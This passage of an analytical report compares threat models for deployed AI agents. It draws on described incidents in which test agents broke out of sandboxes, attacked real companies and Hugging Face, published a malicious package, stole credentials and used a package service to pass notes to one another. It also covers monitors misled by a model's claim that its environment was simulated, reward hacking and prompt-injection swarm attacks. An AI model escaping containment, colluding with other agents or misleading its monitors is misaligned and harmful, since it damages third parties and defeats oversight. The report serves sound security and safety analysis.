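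The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's alignment assessment. Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested for attacks on the test's own infrastructure, while AISI tested for attacks on third parties' software. But a deployer who had seen only OpenAI's result could have wrongly concluded that Astra was the safer model to give open internet access.

AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges and now requires a justification for any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that each task can be solved within its scope. AISI (2026) was still investigating the model's alignment, but said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

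### Test environments that Anthropic believed were closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that some agents in the company's cybersecurity tests had unintended internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the connection open. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the hidden data.

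In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In another test, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

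Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. It had no permission to use those systems and had not known the company existed. It gained access because it could publish to the registry and the scanner installed whatever appeared there.

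By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

An access graph based on the prompt or the planned configuration would have shown no route to the internet. A graph computed from the live configuration, or a harmless test request to an outside address, could have shown the open route. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped, and that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

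Anthropic got no such warning from its studies of the models. Its auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When they later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

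Reviewing a sample of ordinary test runs would probably have missed the problem as well. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed the systems they attacked were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued the task recklessly.

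The change rests partly on experiments in which researchers edited what a model had seen and restarted it from a point in the original transcript. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the incident with Opus 4.7, but would have been a less reliable safeguard with Mythos 5.

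To investigate whether training could also produce such behavior, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

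Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger sandboxes, and added a classifier that checks tool calls before they run and blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards should now block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

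Under another new rule, partners should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, but the second becomes false, and a model may take that statement as evidence that the websites it finds are simulated.

### OpenAI's package service and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) describes agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an isolated environment. The agents had no internet connection, either intended or left open by accident. They could install software packages only through an internal service, which fetched them from public registries and kept copies. In July 2026, the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet.

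The agents then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, they used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the company's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and systems belonging to users of other services. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

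The package service resembles the package mirror in the earlier support-agent example, which put the internet two steps from the agent. An arrangement-only bound would have included the internet, because such a bound must allow for OpenAI's service passing on anything. A tighter bound based on how the service was supposed to work would have excluded the internet, but it depended on an implicit assumption about the model, that the agents could not find a flaw the service's developers had missed.

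Even the worst-case graph would probably have ended at a single node for the internet. OpenAI could have learned from it that its agents might get out, but not that Hugging Face would be the victim or how the agents would get into Hugging Face's systems.

The graph could also have shown that the agents might influence one another. Many workloads shared a credential for the package service, and agents used that access to leave notes for one another. Over time the service became a message board where they exchanged requests, techniques and stolen credentials.

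### The warnings OpenAI had

Agents had already used the route, so OpenAI did not have to rely on a theoretical graph. On May 8, an agent in a training run could not open files its task required and tried to get outside through the package service. By May 26, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed some disallowed internet access. Anyone maintaining an access graph could then have added the route as an observed edge.

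On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On July 5, after the package service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Responders rebuilt the service and restricted access. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

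Studying the model during training could have provided another warning. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for solving tasks in these ways.

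The agents' behavior also depended on the tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. A study that used only solvable tasks could have greatly underestimated the risk.

The harness and instructions also affected the models' behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving the models the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's Codex product could make them less than 1% as likely as before to compromise outside infrastructure. A model that behaves well in a product may therefore behave very differently in a research environment with a short, generic prompt.

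OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It removed the package service from the affected research environment and is putting risky workloads in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. These workloads can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but tasks that need web pages can use a store of cached ones. OpenAI is also changing how it trains and tests models for unauthorized actions. Responders are now expected to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

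### Was missing monitoring the common fault?

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly lumped these incidents together. He explains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic had connected its agents to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. He groups a similar incident at Meta with Anthropic's. His comparison did not include the Replit case, which most resembles AISI's because the agent used access it already had.

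Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, draws a related distinction between "containment failure" at OpenAI and "authority failure" at AISI, meaning that the agent at AISI could do more than anyone had intended to authorize. Stronger sandboxes would not have solved that problem, since AISI's sandbox held.

Martin attributes all the testing incidents to one fault: "they weren't being monitored". The time it took to discover them mostly supports this. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity after three days. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, from January, until August, and the first two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything either. OpenAI says it has since deployed monitoring of agents' reasoning that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

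OpenAI's case also shows that an alert is not enough, since staff investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue. Monitoring has to lead to a decision to stop, sometimes before the agent acts. A monitor that reported the deletion of Lemkin's database a minute later would have helped him recover the data, but only one that could block the command would have prevented the loss.

What an agent writes can also mislead its monitor. When Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the three incidents from its July report, the monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behavior. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted that claim.

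## The argument for starting from reach

In all four incidents, an agent used access that its deployer either did not know about or expected it not to use. People who start from reach argue from such cases that a deployer should establish what an agent can affect before relying on predictions about what it will do. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can yet establish from a model's weights how it will behave under manipulation or in a new setting.
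2. An agent's own actions do harm only along paths that its deployment provides.
3. The deployer can list and check those paths, but usually cannot inspect the weights.
4. The resulting bound on harm survives a change of model.

Conclusion: a threat model for a deployed agent should start from what the agent can reach.

The argument is meant for deployers, such as a company that connects someone else's model to its own email and databases, not for laboratories deciding whether to release a model.

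### An essay about phishing emails

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies the setting in which a model will run. One of their examples is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. An honest colleague might send the same text. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal doesn't need to show it to the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

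Their essay supports the four premises less directly than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse. They say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection, which are central to a reach-based threat model. One reason may be that the model in the phishing example lacks the information it needs to judge the request. An agent facing a planted instruction needs to know where the instruction came from, which a harness could provide, and better training could then help. In many cases of misuse, the deployer is also the attacker. A criminal who sets up an agent to send phishing emails wants it to reach as many people as possible and will not limit its access, so the defenses have to be on the victims' side.

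In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He finds blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful. For example, they accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used.

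O'Keefe's point matters most for agents that need dangerous access to do their jobs. The assistant that summarizes a supplier's emails for Dana in accounts could still pass on an attacker's bank details after the company removes all of the assistant's unnecessary access. The remaining protection has to come from a model that is harder to fool, or from someone who checks the details with the supplier.

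### What tests can establish about a model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a laboratory argues that its models are safe to run without being able to prove it from the weights. One of its claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with experience from earlier models and from adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It also lists ways the argument could fail. The models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, they might recognize tests more often, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

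In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

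The review is good evidence for premise 1 because reviewers who had the developer's own account of the evidence still could not confidently rule out misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes more broadly that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

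Behavior under manipulation is easier to measure, but the results depend heavily on the attacker. By fall 2026, human-written attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They used 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. For each of 100 simulated tasks, the agents had up to 320 tries at making a model call a tool unrelated to its user's request. In one task, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make the model record a blood pressure reading.

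The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model resisted every attempt. The attacking agents all ran on the model named in the column heading.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
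| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

A deployer who tested Gemini 4 Argon only against the weaker attacker would have recorded no failures. Against the stronger attacker, it failed in 13 tasks within 150 tries and in 21 more tasks by the end of testing, so there was no sign that the attacks were reaching a limit.

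These figures are not rates of real theft, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that normally surround the Gemini models and asked mostly for harmless actions. A model that would refuse to steal data might still have complied. The researchers chose harmless actions to test whether a model respects the source of an instruction, separately from whether it recognizes harm. Harmless steps can also add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals, each a routine task for an administrator.

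Someone who starts from the model can correctly reply that behavior can still be estimated and that the estimates are getting better. The swarm found weaknesses that the competition's attacks had missed, and the table gives a deployer good reason to prefer Gemini 4 Argon to the other six models for an agent that reads untrusted text.

But an estimate of how often a model fails doesn't rule out failure. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the model might still fail once in 1,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the trials, and an attacker will try to make it differ. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although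 most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Premise 1 therefore holds if "establish" means more than "estimate".

### Two readings of "provides"

Premise 2 is that an agent's own actions do harm only along paths its deployment provides. If "paths" means only the connections the deployer set up on purpose, the premise is false. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a package service that was supposed to keep them away from it.

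The premise could instead cover every route that the surrounding machines, networks and people allow, including routes through undiscovered flaws. It is then true almost by definition, because a model only produces text and something else has to act on that text. But the deployer's list in premise 3 then has to include the undiscovered flaws. The argument fails if it relies on the narrow meaning to make the list look manageable, then switches to the broad one to make the list look complete.

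An analyst can keep the broad meaning by assuming that the agent might take over any complicated program it can send input to, and then adding everything that program can reach. This bound is safer but looser. If the agent can send input to several such programs, the bound may include most of the company.

The words "own actions" also exclude harm that people do with an agent's output, such as sending a phishing email it wrote, and harm that people suffer by trusting that output. An access graph for a medical chatbot without tools would show a connection to its user, but not whether its advice was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that studying the model makes sense in such cases.

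### Listing the paths

A company that rents a model over the internet cannot see its weights, but it can read its own firewall rules, look up what each access token permits, and test whether a forbidden request is blocked. A laboratory running its own model has the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open one, but under premise 1 the weights don't let them establish how the model will behave. Premise 3 therefore depends mostly on how well the deployer can check the paths.

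Even a careful search can miss test runs that had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained access. Another set of runs also had access, and Anthropic found them only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It had missed them even though it already knew it had a problem with unexpected connections and was looking for them.

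A deployer can make the list easier to complete by blocking every connection and then opening only the ones the agent needs. It no longer has to discover every path, because it wrote the list of permitted ones itself. It still has to check that the block works, though test requests cover only the routes somebody thought to try. It also has to trace what lies behind each connection it opened.

Deployers can check their paths, but they may not do so. In September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan revisited their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and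 testing a model. This doesn't refute premise 3, which is about what a deployer can do, but it gives regulators and customers a reason to ask for evidence that someone has checked the paths.

### When a new model arrives

Companies often replace the model in an agent and leave everything else unchanged, as Anthropic did with its incident-response agent. A bound based only on the agent's arrangement then stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the model.

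Some experimental evidence also favors controls outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all their secrets. The filtering task was probably unusually easy, because the testers had planted the secrets and knew what the filter should look for, while a company trying to stop an agent from leaking anything confidential has no such short list.

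However, the bound holds for a new model only if the barriers also hold against it. A stronger model may find a flaw in a proxy that the previous one missed, or write a request that a tired reviewer is more likely to approve. The defenders in the swarm experiment were models, not proxies or reviewers, but the experiment shows that a barrier's record against weaker attackers can be a poor guide to how well it will stop stronger ones.

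Starting from reach avoids assumptions about what a model is inclined to do, but it still relies on an assumption about which barriers the model is able to break. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, and some of today's barriers may hold for the same reason. A deployer who installs a stronger model therefore needs to test the barriers again.

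Some barriers need less retesting than others. If a company deletes the agent's only credential for the billing system, the agent has none left to misuse, although it might find another elsewhere. A proxy that inspects every billing request gives the agent more freedom, but the proxy may have bugs.

In its risk report, Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards than about its models. It calls unnoticed, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but considers itself only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it existed. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favor spending more on control, likewise say that agent security is "not a solved problem" and will keep up with agents' abilities only if companies invest enough in it.

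### A ceiling on harm

If all four premises hold, the deployer gets a ceiling on the harm an agent can do through its own actions. Let R be the set of possible outcomes of a run, including the one in which nothing goes wrong. Let h(o) be the harm from outcome o, and p(o) the probability that a run with a particular model ends that way. Then

Σ p(o) × h(o) ≤ max h(o), taken over every outcome o in R

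The left side is the average harm per run, which depends on the model. The right side is the worst possible harm, which is the same for every model that the barriers can contain. Reachability analysis supplies R, and the deployer has to judge how bad each outcome would be, but neither step gives the probabilities of the outcomes.

An upper limit on the harm an agent could do can also be too high to be useful. For an agent with open internet access, the worst outcome might be an attack on almost anyone, and a testing institute cannot decide from this whether to run the agent.

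The argument also doesn't show that limits on access are enough by themselves. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's critique of Kapoor and Narayanan, disputes their thesis that control without alignment can sufficiently reduce the risk. Someone could agree with the critique and still accept all four premises, which concern only where to start. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They may be right, but that depends on what each kind of work costs and how well it succeeds, and the premises cover neither.

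An agent with a higher ceiling on its losses can still lose less on average. In a made-up example, one agent could destroy a database worth $10 million, and does so in one run in a million. Another could lose at most $50,000, and does so in one run in 1,000. A deployer who looked only at the ceilings would wrongly start by restricting the first agent, because its ceiling is 200 times higher. The second agent loses more on average, at $50 per run compared with $10 for the first.

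But the deployer would struggle to confirm that the first agent's failure rate is so low. Showing by tests alone that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. After 30,000 such runs, the deployer could be confident only that the rate was below one in 10,000, which allows for an average loss of up to $1,000 per run. If the deployer instead kept a backup that the agent could not access, and this reduced the worst loss to $100,000, the average loss would fall by a factor of 100 whatever the true failure rate was.

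## The argument for starting from the model

Four reasons support starting from the model. First, the ceiling on harm holds only if the deployment's barriers can contain the model, and finding out whether they can requires studying it. The other three are that some harm crosses no barrier, copies of the model may be outside the deployer's control, and some agents need dangerous access to do their jobs.

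### Barriers that stop one model and not the next

When a model can find a flaw in the software that confines it, the access graph gains an edge even though nobody changed the configuration. This is how OpenAI's package service became a route to the internet.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three models' attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges. Its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. An access graph based on the network's intended design would have been the same for all three models, and it would have been wrong about what the two Astra models could reach.

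Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But a setup error had given the model a head start, no security team was watching the network, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

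Models have been improving at hacking faster than most companies review their defenses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models precisely.

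The paths open to a model also depend on how long it can work. For these estimates, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would probably have improved the results further. Raising an agent's token budget may therefore open a path even if the model and its access stay the same.

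The best reply to this argument is that some barriers hold even against much stronger models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break most of the medium and hard targets, and neither model broke any of the "elite" ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview on curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that it was an advance in finding new ones. Companies using the model reported many more flaws, but they also spent far more on the search.

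Defenders can also use a strong model to test their own barriers before an agent or an attacker does. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed to Epoch AI's readers that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, though it said nothing about agents specifically.

These are good reasons to use simple, well-audited software as a barrier, or to remove a credential so that there is nothing to break. A deployer still has to consider the model, because someone has to judge which barriers it can get through.

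### Harm that needs only a conversation

The access graph for a chatbot without tools is the same whether the chatbot can only suggest recipes or could guide someone through making a chemical weapon. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "uplift", where a model helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where the model carries out the attack itself. Uplift requires no access beyond the conversation, because the attacker supplies the rest. A persuasive model can also get a user to reveal a password or send money to a stranger through conversation alone.

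Other conversations harm the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Often no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation and try to calm the situation. Other tests cover users under 18, including conversations about eating disorders and emotional dependence on the model. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the tests for teenagers. OpenAI could not have learned anything about these categories by taking away the model's tools. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the scores don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

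Someone who starts from the deployment can reply that much of the protection is still outside the weights. OpenAI also tested the conversations about self-harm and violence with a separate system that combines warning signs from several conversations. ChatGPT limits the sensitive content teenagers see, encourages them to take breaks, and offers parental controls. Another company could put the same weights in an app with none of these protections. The best defense against misuse may also be on the victim's side, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about phishing.

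This reply supports studying the whole deployment, including its audience, but an access graph still leaves out what the chatbot will say.

### Weights that someone else runs

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can deploy it with their own choice of harness, tools and network routes, so the original developer's limits no longer apply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor every use, ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's own tests of open models.

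In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. Open models released during most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

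Open models can also be much cheaper to run. One run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. However, DeepSeek got less far into the network, and even GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) still concluded in August that unaided attacks on weakly defended company networks were no longer limited to a few closed models.

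Potential targets of such attacks can still use reachability analysis. A hospital can work out how an intruder might get from the internet to its patient records, and close those routes without knowing which model the intruder will use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders may have a temporary advantage. AISI similarly treats the months before open models catch up as time to prepare. But the hospital needs tests of models to decide how capable an attacker it should prepare for.

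A laboratory can treat its own weights as a node in an access graph. OpenAI has encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, and restricted who can use them. An agent able to copy those files to an outside machine could bypass every other limit on the deployment. Reachability analysis can therefore help prevent a theft, but it cannot limit what the thief does afterwards.

Open and stolen weights also weaken part of the case for starting from the model. A test of what a model is inclined to do may not apply to a copy that someone has retrained, so the useful evidence for these weights is mostly about what the model can do.

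### When the task requires dangerous access

An agent that repairs production servers has to be able to change them. A company can limit it to certain servers and commands, but the command that restarts a failed service can also interrupt a healthy one. Once the company has removed all the access the agent doesn't need, the access graph is the same in good runs and bad ones, and only the agent's behavior differs. Yang and colleagues found that models given identical tools differed widely in how often they made needlessly powerful choices.

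Access graphs also become less informative as agents get more access. Suppose a company has two agents that can each reach all 11 nodes in the support-agent example. The reachable sets are identical, so the company can't use them to decide which agent to restrict first or which model to run in either. The cautious bound that assumes the agent can take over any complicated program has the same problem, because it lists nearly everything the company owns without showing where to start.

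Careful design can often separate useful access from dangerous access. In an example from OpenAI's guide to agent security, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains planted instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent can inspect the code, run approved tests and propose a fix, but it cannot merge the fix into the main code, and the repository's rules block the unsafe changes. If the agent follows the planted instructions, it may waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change won't reach production.

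The guide also suggests ranking reachable effects by whether they are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. By that standard, deleting a server's only backup is much worse than restarting the server.

This works well for the coding agent because a proposed fix is useful even if a person merges it hours later. An agent that responds to outages at night is less useful if it has to wait for somebody to wake up. The invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription is also a hard case, because it needed access to payments and the renewal looked like a normal payment. For such agents, a company can reduce the loss from a bad action but still depends on the model not to take one.

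### Reach as a function of ability

The two kinds of threat model fit together if the analyst states how able the model is assumed to be. Let a stand for that ability, and label each edge e in the access graph with k(e), the lowest ability that can use it. An edge that the deployer provided on purpose has a label of 0. An edge through a barrier has a higher label, which depends on how hard the barrier is to break. The reachable set is then

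R(a) = everything the agent can reach using only edges with k(e) ≤ a

The fixpoint calculation works as before, except that it skips edges with labels above a. Raising a can add edges but never removes any, so

if a ≤ b, then R(a) ⊆ R(b)

At a = 0, the set contains only what the agent can reach through connections the deployer provided. If a is high enough to break every barrier, the set becomes the worst-case bound for that graph. Values in between give a behavior-aware bound whose assumption about the model is explicit, so others can challenge it.

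The labels also restore a ranking. The ability needed to reach a resource by one path is the highest label on that path, and the resource's level is the lowest of these values across all its paths. Suppose two paths lead to the billing system. One passes through a proxy labeled 3 and then an old server labeled 1, so it needs an ability of 3. The other passes through a gateway labeled 2. Billing is therefore at level 2, and improving the proxy would not raise it. Strengthening the gateway to 4 would raise billing to level 3, because the path through the proxy would then be the easier way in.

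Nobody can measure these labels precisely. A single number hides differences between skills, such as those Epoch AI found between exploiting flaws and discovering them. There is also usually no sharp line between models that can break a barrier and models that cannot. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A deployer should therefore treat a barrier as open to any model that has broken it even once, and leave some margin for what the tests missed.

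### A stronger model and a larger loss

The reachable set shows what a model could damage, but not how often it will try. A simple estimate combines the two:

expected harm = tasks × rate of harmful attempts × loss per completed attempt

The rate comes from studying the model in conditions like the deployment's. It should include attempts caused by manipulation and mistakes as well as misalignment. The loss depends on R(a). The formula assumes every attempt succeeds, so if controls stop some, the result should be multiplied by the share that get through.

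A hypothetical company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year. A harmful action costs the company $1 million if the agent has broad access and $10,000 if it has narrow access. One model attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and another does so in 0.1%.

| Rate of harmful attempts | Loss of $1 million each | Loss of $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $10,000 |

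In this example, narrowing the access reduces expected harm by a factor of 100, and choosing the better-behaved model reduces it by a factor of 10. Each change is useful even after the other has been made. A company that has already narrowed the access can still save $90,000 a year by switching models, if the barriers hold.

Now suppose the better-behaved model is also the stronger one. The company currently runs the 1% model with narrow access, at an expected cost of $100,000. It installs the 0.1% model and expects the cost to fall to $10,000. But the new model can get through a barrier that stopped the old one, and reaches the systems where a harmful action costs $1 million. The expected cost is now

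1,000 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1 million

The new model makes a tenth as many harmful attempts as the old one but causes ten times as much expected harm. The company can be worse off even if the new model doesn't use the new path every time. If one in 11 of its harmful attempts causes the larger loss, the expected cost is $100,000, the same as with the old model. At any higher share, the upgrade leaves the company worse off.

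Real improvements in behavior may be too small to offset a new path. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Halving the rate offsets at most a doubling of the loss. In OpenAI's automated tests of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That is an 18-fold reduction in successful attacks, but the loss in the example rose 100-fold. OpenAI had used automated attacks of this kind to train Astra, so other attackers may succeed more often.

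Different tests can rank two models in opposite orders, as OpenAI's and AISI's did for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployer should therefore try a range of rates in the formula and check whether the decision changes between the lowest and the highest.

The three factors also affect one another. A company that trusts a new model may give it more tasks, and ten times as many tasks would cancel a tenfold fall in the rate. A misaligned model might behave well until it can reach something valuable. A rate measured with narrow access would then underestimate the rate with broad access.

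### Releasing, deploying and replacing a model

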